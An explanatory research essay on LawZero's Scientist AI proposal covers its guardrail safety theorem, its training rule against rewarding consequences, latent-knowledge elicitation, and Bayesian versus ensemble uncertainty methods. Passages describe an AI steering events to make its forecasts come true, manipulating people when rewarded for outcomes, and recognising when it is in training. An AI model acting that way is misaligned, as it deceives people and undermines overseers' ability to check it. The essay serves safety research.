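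Bengio's team expects "X is true" to keep its ordinary meaning because one fact can explain many reports, measurements and translations, which takes fewer bits than explaining each separately. But a false theory that many sources repeat consistently can also explain their reports in few bits, and only contrary evidence would count against it. The team treats this part of its argument as an assumption that needs testing. It also rules out starting from a pretrained language model, which would presumably retain the characters it had learned to imitate.

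### Training without rewards for consequences

A system can make its predictions accurate by steering events. In *The Case for Scientist AI*, LawZero imagines a World Cup player who predicts that Brazil will lose and then makes the prediction come true by playing badly for Brazil. To avoid giving the Predictor a similar incentive, developers must never train it by rewarding an answer for what happens after the answer is released. This rules out reinforcement learning from real-world outcomes, as well as comparing saved versions of the network after release and keeping the one whose forecasts came true most often. Developers could add the observed outcomes to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

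The Predictor would still have to forecast the effects of its own answers. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the system announces 5%, but a 95% chance if it announces 95%, because depositors would panic. Both forecasts would be accurate. A separate program, the scaffold, would choose between them by explicit rules that people could audit, such as preferring the less harmful one. In training, developers would ask the system what would happen if it gave a particular answer, without rewarding it for the effects of that answer. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions is an open problem.

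The 2026 paper also defines this neutrality mathematically, as a symmetry. In one example, a marker moves left or right along a line, and the announced probability of a step to the right becomes the actual probability, within limits. A predictor could steer the marker to +10 by announcing a high probability when the marker is to the left of +10 and a low one when it is to the right. The symmetry rules this out by requiring the forecasts at −5 to mirror those at +5. But it still allows steering towards 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio's team proved that the exact posterior has this symmetry. They leave for future work the question of how the symmetry relates to the practical rule against rewarding consequences.

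### Where each prior comes in

The proposal uses two probability distributions that are easy to confuse. The *prior over causal models* gives more weight to models with shorter descriptions. Together with the data, it determines the posterior, and therefore the Predictor's target. The *initialisation distribution* is a network prior, a distribution over predictors that developers sample from when they give the network random starting weights. A law of physics with a short description could have a large weight in the prior over causal models even if almost no randomly initialised network would make predictions that follow it.

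The safety theorem relies on the initialisation distribution. No real training run would match the posterior exactly, so Bengio's team asks what sort of imperfect predictor is likely to result from training.

Developers choose a harmful event to avoid. A guardrail then uses the Predictor's own estimates to withhold any answer that would raise the log-odds of this event too much. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with the guardrail, its answers together would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a set limit, compared with giving no answers.

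Nearly all randomly initialised predictors are useless, so it would not be reassuring that few of them are dangerous. The theorem therefore groups predictors into bands with similar training loss and uses two quantities:

- **R_shell** is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band under the initialisation distribution.
- **C_bad** is an upper limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band.

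At every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

For example, if R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 10,000, the probability would be at most one in 100,000. These values are made up, and nobody has measured either quantity. The bound holds because, after training, the share of dangerous predictors in each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, and the overall probability is an average over the bands. The theorem would hold even if training always produced a dangerous predictor, but C_bad would then be at least a billion in this example, making the bound 100% or more and therefore useless to developers.

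The full safety case needs more than the theorem:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior satisfies the symmetry condition | Proved |
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved from the definitions |
| The Predictor approaches the posterior on the questions it meets in use | Assumed |
| Confident errors then become rare | Proved from that assumption |
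| The candidates include a correct causal model | Assumed |
| "X is true" keeps its intended meaning | Argued informally |
| R_shell and C_bad are small | Argued informally |
| The exact posterior would be safe with the guardrail | Assumed |

### Whether dangerous predictors are rare

*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) illustrates the argument for a small R_shell with the board game Go. If only one move in 100 is good and winning takes 100 good moves, random play wins with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁰. The 2026 paper applies similar reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose serious harm requires the guardrail to miss 100 warnings for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors would miss any given warning, and the misses were independent, a fraction of only 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would miss all 10,000. The paper presents this only as an illustration,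 and its theorem doesn't assume independence.

The independence assumption fits networks poorly, however, because the same weights produce every answer. One wrong rule, such as "gradual persuasion is harmless", could cause all 10,000 misses. If one in a billion predictors in a band followed that rule, the share of dangerous predictors would be at least one in a billion, far more than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The network prior's bias towards simple functions makes this more plausible, since one wrong rule is simpler than thousands of separate mistakes. The insecure-code experiments also show that narrow training can change answers to many unrelated questions at once, although those models had learned from ordinary human text.

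An appendix to the 2026 paper gives a geometric version of the argument. Suppose a predictor can deviate from the posterior in a million independent directions, all equally likely, and that 10,000 of them matter for a particular harm. On average, those directions contain 1% of the squared deviation, and the probability that they contain more than 2% is below about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰. But real deviations need not be equally likely in every direction. According to the appendix, the estimate can break down if the harmful deviations barely affect the loss and take up much of the volume in a band.

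C_bad would be 1 if training sampled each band in proportion to the initialisation distribution. This is close to the sceptic's first premise, that a trained network is roughly a draw from the posterior under the network prior. Bengio's safety case therefore relies on a weaker version of an assumption the sceptic used to argue against Bayesian methods. Mingard and colleagues' evidence for that assumption doesn't support any particular value of C_bad, because it comes from ordinary test images, and a predictor's danger may depend on very unusual questions.

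The argument for a small C_bad is that nothing in training directly rewards harmful consequences. This removes one important reason to expect dangerous predictors, but training could still favour them by accident if their errors were easy to learn. Bengio's team suggests comparing predictors with similar losses to see whether features that affect training, such as their gradients, also predict dangerous behaviour.

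These claims are easier to refute with tests than to confirm. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would show that R_shell is large. Showing by random sampling that a share is below one in a billion would take about three billion draws from that band, all of them harmless. Random initialisation would almost never produce a capable network to test, as Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for the small model Pythia 31M shows.

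### Safe by the posterior's own estimate

In the theorem, the exact posterior determines which predictors count as dangerous. This turns much of the generalisation problem into an optimisation problem, because developers only have to approximate the posterior closely enough. Bengio's team explicitly leaves open whether the posterior itself identifies the relevant hazards.

Suppose that under one theory, with a posterior probability of 0.1%, releasing an answer would certainly cause a disaster. Under all the other theories, the risk is 1% whether or not the system releases it. Releasing the answer raises the average risk from 1% to about 1.1%, and the log-odds by only about 0.1. A guardrail with a threshold above that increase would allow the release. If the improbable theory were true, the disaster would follow, but the predictor could still count as safe. The 2025 harm bounds used the most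 cautious of the plausible theories, whereas this guardrail uses an average, so it gives less protection against improbable theories.

Training the network to match the same posterior more closely would not prevent this disaster. Developers would need data that distinguish the theories, a prior that gives the true one more weight, or a more cautious rule.

Small risks could also add up. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects added, a risk of one in 10,000 would rise to about 69%. The paper therefore needs a separate assumption that the exact posterior, with the guardrail, stays within the overall limit over a whole period of use.

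The network prior also directly affects how the Predictor generalises from the finite set of questions it is trained on. Bengio's team assumes that the Predictor will approach the posterior on the questions that arise in use, which leaves much of the out-of-distribution problem unaddressed. Even under this assumption, the result only makes confident errors rare. If one plan in a million triggered such an error, an agent searching through millions of plans might find it. The paper leaves adversarial questions of this kind to future work.

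### Latent knowledge and intractability

To elicit latent knowledge, the proposal would express the unknowns in ordinary language. Developers could ask for the probability of "the diamond is in the vault" instead of "a person would say that the diamond is in the vault". The Explainer's output would have to include the unknowns behind an answer, and the Predictor would estimate their probabilities. A misleading explanation would tend to make these probabilities inconsistent, which would increase the training loss.

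Bengio describes this as a partial solution. A capable system might answer "unknown" to a question it could answer correctly, but with enough data and computing power, its confident answers should be trustworthy. Developers could then block any action unless the system was confident that it was safe. Future harm is rarely certain, so they would ask whether the posterior probability of harm lies in a given range, such as 0.90 to 0.95. That question has a definite answer even when nobody knows whether the harm will occur.

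The data format could help with the faulty sensor described earlier. If the record is "the sensor registered no harm", it remains true when the sensor fails, so it no longer counts as evidence that "harm" means recorded harm. But the data then contain fewer direct examples of harm, and the meaning of "harm occurred" depends more on the prior and on how the phrase connects to other statements. Bengio said the meanings of such unknowns might drift and suggested checking them against an ordinary language model. The 2026 paper also acknowledges that the network might contain knowledge that it cannot express in words.

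Nobody can compute the posterior exactly either. Bengio's team replies that the accuracy claims apply only in the limit of enough data and computing power, and that until then developers should leave wide safety margins and withhold answers when the system is uncertain. The team also argues that approximation errors do not give the Predictor an incentive to influence the world. This reasonably answers the worry about hidden goals, but an error can be catastrophic even if no goal caused it. Choosing a wide enough margin also requires some idea of how far the Predictor is from the exact posterior, which is hard to judge when nobody can compute that posterior.

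### Which part would make it safe

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) relies on two design choices: separating claims from facts, and never rewarding answers for their real-world consequences. It calls the training rule "the heart of the safety case". Developers could adopt both without approximating a posterior. An ensemble trained on the same rewritten records, with no reward for consequences, would also lack the incentive to steer events that such rewards create. The 2026 paper says that some non-Bayesian approaches would probably satisfy its symmetry condition.

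Bayesian inference has a clearer role in judging facts that the data do not contain. A model can learn from ordinary training that someone asserted X, but the training provides no label for whether X is true. A posterior over causal models gives "X is true" a definite probability and keeps some probability on competing explanations. This makes the Bayesian posterior a useful training target for honest answers about unobserved facts, but using this target does not require a posterior over the network's weights.

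If developers rewarded the Predictor for the consequences of its answers, it would have an incentive to manipulate people, even if its target were called Bayesian. If they trained it towards a posterior over raw text, it would learn to predict what people write, including their lies. The main protection against hidden goals therefore seems to come from the training rule, with help from the data format. Neither ensures that the posterior will favour the right theory in an unfamiliar situation.

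### Criticism and experiments

Most of the detailed criticism predates the 2026 theorem. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post about the 2025 version of the proposal, argues that the system would have the same kind of alignment failures as AI agents. It also objects to the idea of an AI that can predict the world but cannot model itself. The 2026 version partly addresses this second objection by treating the system's released predictions as variables in its model of the world.

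*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* points out that no theorem about training can stop someone from adding a scaffold that gives goals to a harmless predictor. The 2026 paper requires scaffolds to use explicit, audited rules, but does not show that an agent built this way would be safe. In a 2026 interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that making AI honest requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data. Wiblin, the interviewer, reports that Bengio now believes the Predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Wiblin also reports critics' concerns that the method may be less sound in practice and may arrive too late to matter.

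By late November 2026, LawZero had not reported training a Predictor of the kind the theorem describes. The one experimental paper on LawZero's research page tests whether existing language models can detect changes to their internal activity. Models with 8 to 32 billion weights could tell which sentence the researchers had disturbed, often with perfect accuracy. Some could also learn to distinguish random noise from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network. The researchers suggest that these signals might let a model recognise when it is in training. That would matter for a safety case based on how predictors behave during tests, but the experiment does not test the Scientist AI design.

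Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, present the Predictor as one safeguard alongside access controls, independent checks and monitoring, and report no experiments with it. In September 2026, LawZero secured 300 million Canadian dollars from the Canadian and German governments, partly to pay for computing power, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero's project descriptions for MATS include testing whether contextualization reduces biases learned from unreliable sources. LawZero is also studying ensembles, calibration and other ways to estimate uncertainty in partly trained models. It is especially interested in training networks to approximate posteriors over things the data do not show directly, such as the source of a text.

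## Whether a better prior needs Bayesian inference

The sceptic's fourth premise is that a developer who knows of a better prior could add it to ordinary training as a penalty, without a posterior over networks. This is exactly true in simple models but only partly true in neural networks, where some priors cannot be turned into a usable penalty.

### Turning a prior into a penalty

Weight decay is the penalty that corresponds to a Gaussian prior. In the same way, any weight prior with a density becomes a term in the training loss:

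loss = −log p(D | w) − log p(w)

Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023) note in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* that a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, penalizes the absolute sizes of the weights. This penalty tends to set many weights to exactly zero.

A two-feature linear model shows what a penalty keeps and what it loses. Suppose the first feature is 1 if a photograph shows a waterbird and the second is 1 if it shows water. The features always agree in training, so the only input that constrains the weights is (1, 1), with output 1. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so fitting the data requires w₁ + w₂ = 1, which doesn't determine either weight. For a waterbird on land, the input is (1, 0) and the prediction is w₁.

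If the weights have independent Gaussian priors centred on zero, with variances v₁ and v₂, the posterior for w₁ has

mean = v₁ / (v₁ + v₂), variance = v₁v₂ / (v₁ + v₂)

The matching penalty is w₁²/(2v₁) + w₂²/(2v₂). Among weights that add up to 1, it is smallest when w₁ = v₁/(v₁ + v₂), which is also the posterior mean of w₁.

| Prior variances | Posterior mean | Posterior variance | Prediction with the penalty |
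|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

A prior that discourages reliance on water moves the prediction from 0.5 to 0.99, and the penalty does this just as well as Bayesian inference. But the penalty gives only a single prediction with no measure of uncertainty, so a prediction of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.71 looks the same as a prediction of 0.5 that the data firmly support.

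An ensemble can restore the variance, but only if its training uses the second prior correctly. Suppose a developer draws each member's initial weights from that prior and then trains without a penalty. Both inputs are 1, so gradient descent changes the two weights by the same amount, and a member that starts at (a, b) ends with w₁ = (1 + a − b)/2. The ensemble's mean for w₁ is still 0.5, as it was under the first prior. If training instead penalizes each weight for moving away from its starting value, with the penalty's strength divided by that weight's prior variance, the mean of w₁ is 0.99 and its variance is 0.0099. These members are exact posterior samples, so premise 4 holds completely in this model.

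### Where the penalty and the average part company

A network's output is not linear in its weights, so the most probable weights need not give the average prediction. Suppose a network's output on an unfamiliar input is e^φ, where the weight φ has a standard Gaussian prior and the data do not constrain it. The MAP solution is φ = 0, which gives an output of 1, but the Bayesian model average is e^½, or about 1.65.

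The MAP solution also depends on how the developer parameterizes the network. If the developer trains w = e^φ instead of φ, with the same beliefs, the prior density of w peaks at about 0.37. The penalty therefore now gives an output of about 0.37, while the average output remains 1.65. Qiu and colleagues point out that a suitable change of parameters can make any setting of the weights the MAP solution.

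A different penalty might reproduce the posterior mean. *On Bayesian estimation and proximity operators* (Gribonval and Nikolova, 2018) shows that when estimating an unknown quantity from a measurement with Gaussian noise, some penalty reproduces the posterior mean for any prior, but it is generally not the penalty that comes from that prior. *Can one regularizer reproduce posterior means at two noise levels?* (Liu, 2026) proves that no single penalty can reproduce the posterior mean at two different noise levels if the quantity lies within a bounded range and is not already known exactly.

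Suppose the quantity is equally likely to be −1 or 1, and the measurement is 0.5. The posterior mean is 0.46 if the noise variance is 1, and 0.96 if the noise variance is 0.25. Averaging four independent measurements cuts the noise variance to a quarter, so a developer who collected more data would need a new penalty. Gaussian priors are an exception, which is why one penalty is enough in the two-feature example.

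Using the wrong penalty may add little error. In one of Liu's examples, reusing a penalty designed for a noise variance of 2 when the variance was 3 added about 0.0026 to the mean squared error, for a quantity whose variance was 1. Nobody has measured the corresponding increase for a large network on unfamiliar inputs. A penalty can also work better than posterior sampling. By the dead-pixel lemma, posterior samples keep random weights on inputs that never varied in training, whereas weight decay removes those weights.

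### Priors over functions and programs

A penalty on weights works least well when the developer wants to favour particular functions. Suppose 1,000 settings of the weights compute function A, each with a prior probability of 0.0001, and one setting computes function B, with a prior probability of 0.001. If both functions fit the data equally well, the posterior favours A by 100 to 1, but the penalty favours B because each setting for A is less probable than the setting for B. To fix this, a developer would have to penalise −log P(f), which means adding up the probability of every setting that computes f, and nobody can do that for a large network.

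Qiu and colleagues studied a substitute that corrects for how densely the weights cover the space of functions. It maximises

log p(D | w) + log p(w) − ½ log det J(w)

where the matrix J measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to small changes in its weights, averaged over a chosen set of inputs. The choice of inputs matters, because a probability density over functions on infinitely many inputs is generally not well defined.

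This objective becomes infinite if some change to the weights leaves every output unchanged, because the determinant of J is then zero. Training could make it infinite by switching off a hidden unit, even if the network then fitted the data badly. The exact method can also need orders of magnitude more computation and memory than ordinary training. Qiu and colleagues therefore developed a less demanding approximation, which tended to improve calibration, although ordinary MAP training often matched its accuracy.

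Even without these problems, the most probable function may not be close to the average. In the e^φ example, the correction moves the output from 1 to 0.37, which is farther from the average of 1.65.

Bengio's prior over short programs is even harder to turn into a penalty. In principle, the penalty would be the length of the shortest program that computes the same function as the network. No algorithm can find that length in general, and it changes in whole bits, so it has no gradient that training could use.

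This does not by itself favour Bayesian inference, because HMC also follows the gradient of log p(w) and so cannot use such a prior either. But if a developer can generate examples from the prior, they can train a network on them. McCoy and Griffiths used this method to distil a prior over formal languages into a network's starting weights, and the network then learned new languages by ordinary training. Premise 4 is therefore too narrow if "regularisation" means adding a penalty, but ordinary training may still be able to use a prior that has no usable penalty by learning from examples generated from it.

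### Four possible advantages of a posterior

In the LessWrong dispute, Skalse listed four ways an explicitly Bayesian method might still be better than an ensemble, but called them speculative until there was a concrete algorithm to analyse. The sceptic asked what developers would do with posterior samples. An argument for the Bayesian approach should name something developers could do with the samples that would improve generalisation and would not work without the posterior.

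An ensemble might have to be enormous to approximate the posterior well, and a Bayesian method might do it with far less computation. The sceptic expected posterior samples to vary little in practice, in which case a small ensemble would be enough.

Bayesian methods for fine-tuning can take less time and memory than an ensemble. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) describes a method that takes about 1.23 times as long to train as a single fine-tuned model and needs almost no extra memory, whereas an ensemble of three takes about three times as much of both. But methods of this kind keep the pretrained network fixed and model uncertainty only in a small set of added weights, so they are not necessarily closer than an ensemble to the posterior over the whole network. HMC comes closer, but it takes far more computation than an ensemble.

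**Provable guarantees.** Mathematicians can often prove more about a random draw from a posterior than about the result of SGD. For example, Madhow and Wang's generalisation bound covers random draws but not networks trained in the usual way. The sceptic replied that Bayesian methods have no general guarantee against rare failures either, and that any such guarantee requires further assumptions about the prior and the data. The harm bounds by Bengio and colleagues support both sides, because they use the posterior to go a step further but require the true theory to be among the candidates. Their proof also does not cover a rough approximation to the posterior.

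**Rare events.** Skalse suggested that a Bayesian learner might make it easier to condition on something very improbable, such as a particular complex plan being carried out. Suppose theory A has a posterior probability of 99% and theory B has 1%. A gives the plan a one-in-a-billion chance, and B gives it one in a million. If the plan is carried out, B's probability rises to about 91%. An ensemble of five posterior draws would have a 95% chance of not including B, in which case it could not make this update.

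The sceptic did not consider this important. The advantage also applies only when the system observes the plan. If people instead ask what would happen if they carried out the plan themselves, their choice is not evidence for B, so A stays at 99%. A guardrail that checks proposed actions mostly has to answer questions like this. The difficulty is then finding the improbable theories that predict harm, which a directed search might do without a full posterior.

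The sceptic agreed that a prior people can read and edit would be valuable, but argued that the whole difficulty is building predictors that people can interpret and that model the world as well as the most capable systems. The sceptic thought an ensemble of such predictors would bring most of the benefit.

The two-feature example supports the sceptic. A developer who knows which weight applies to the water feature can reduce its prior variance or increase its penalty, with the same effect on the prediction. In a real network, nobody knows what most of the weights do, and using a Gaussian prior over them in a Bayesian method doesn't make that prior easier to interpret.

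Readable features also do not automatically generalise better. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested classifiers that used the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The autoencoder had about 131,000 features, with written descriptions available for them. On eight datasets with covariate shift, including text translated into another language and questions about cartoon characters in place of historical figures, these classifiers often generalised worse than ordinary logistic regression on the model's raw activity.

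### Bayesian inference on small parts of large models

The sceptic suggested putting a small Bayesian classifier on top of a large, fixed network, which avoids most of the extra computation. The simplest version, Bayesian logistic regression, takes little computation, so if it brought large benefits, developers could already have them. The sceptic guessed that few people used it because ensembles worked well enough.

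The only evidence in the discussion was a commenter's recollection of the 2021 attempt at DeepMind, which had not improved on an ensemble. The commenter attributed it to Adam Gleave, then an intern there. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) reports experiments from Gleave's internship, but it tested only ensembles. These were copies of small language models, fine-tuned to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. Each copy had a new random final layer and was trained on a different random half of the data.

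When Gleave and Irving used disagreement among an ensemble's members to choose which comparisons people should label, the resulting models were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons. They then generated labels from a known model so that they could measure each prediction's error exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. Extrapolating, they suggested that thousands of members might be enough. They suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. If the recollection is accurate, the Bayesian classifier failed to beat a weak competitor, which is little evidence of how it would compare with a diverse ensemble.

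*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison by researchers at ETH Zurich, includes the test missing from the 2022 paper. The Bayesian method was a linear reward model with a Laplace approximation for its weights, and the ensemble was 20 small networks. Both took the internal activations of a frozen language model as input. The researchers trained both on three datasets of preferences between pairs of answers, then tested them on a separate benchmark. The score rewarded confident correct answers and penalised confident wrong ones.

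The Bayesian model had the best score in most settings, but the ensemble beat it on one of the three training sets, and the two were about equally well calibrated. The researchers did not recommend either method. Starting from a language model that had already learned to predict preferences made more difference than the choice of method. The comparison does not isolate the effect of Bayesian inference, because one method used a linear model and the other networks.

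The clearest results on unfamiliar questions come from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by freezing its pretrained weights and adding a small trainable correction to them. The correction is the sum of a few simple components, usually eight. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proposes DALorRA, which learns the probability of switching on each component and averages the predictions over ten random selections of components. Zhang, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-weight model, on elementary science questions and tested it on harder school science questions and college physics. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

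| Method | School science: accuracy | School science: calibration error | College physics: accuracy | College physics: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 81.5% | 14.5% | 42.4% | 38.4% |
| With weight decay (MAP) | 80.0% | 16.5% | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Ensemble | 79.6% | 11.4% | 44.4% | 26.8% |
| Laplace approximation | 81.1% | 7.8% | 46.2% | 13.2% |
| Variational inference (BLoB) | 78.7% | 7.0% | 47.0% | 12.3% |
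| DALorRA | 81.6% | 6.2% | 47.2% | 15.5% |
| Sparsity penalty (SoRA) | 69.8% | 7.4% | 47.1% | 16.2% |

The Bayesian methods were much better calibrated than the ensemble on both tests, and about as accurate. This counts against the sceptic's guess that an ensemble provides nearly all of the benefit, at least when its members are fine-tuned copies of one model. But the physics test had only 102 questions, so accuracy differences of a few percentage points there mean little. The approximations were not always reliable. With the older Llama 2, the Laplace approximation had a calibration error of 46% on one familiar dataset, compared with 13% for the MAP solution.

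Weight decay did not help, which is consistent with the benefit coming from averaging over a posterior. But SoRA, which keeps a single setting of the weights and penalises the size of each component's contribution, was nearly as well calibrated as the Bayesian methods on physics. It lost a lot of accuracy on school science, so it is not a full substitute for them. DALorRA also remained competitive when Zhang and colleagues replaced the ten random selections with a single averaged one. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from how these methods restrict the correction during training, which is the kind of effect premise 4 predicts.

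None of these tests used data designed to fit both a right rule and a wrong one. Probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activity, do face that ambiguity. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained to recognise true statements failed on simple changes such as negation. Marks and Tegmark suggested that such probes may detect features that merely correlated with truth in the training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes also struggle with long texts and multi-turn conversations.

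The two-feature model shows when a Bayesian probe would help. Let the first feature be whether a diamond is in the vault and the second be whether a person watching the camera would believe it is. If the large model represents both equally strongly, equal prior variances give a prediction of 0.5 with a variance of 0.5 when the diamond is there but looks missing, so the variance shows that the prediction is uncertain. Suppose instead that the model represents the truth at a tenth of the strength, so the training input is (0.1, 1). On the input (0.1, 0), the same prior gives a prediction of about 0.01 with a variance of 0.0099, so the Bayesian probe is wrong and its low variance gives no warning. Raising the prior variance of the first weight or weakening its penalty would correct this, but a developer would first have to know which part of the model's activity represents the truth.
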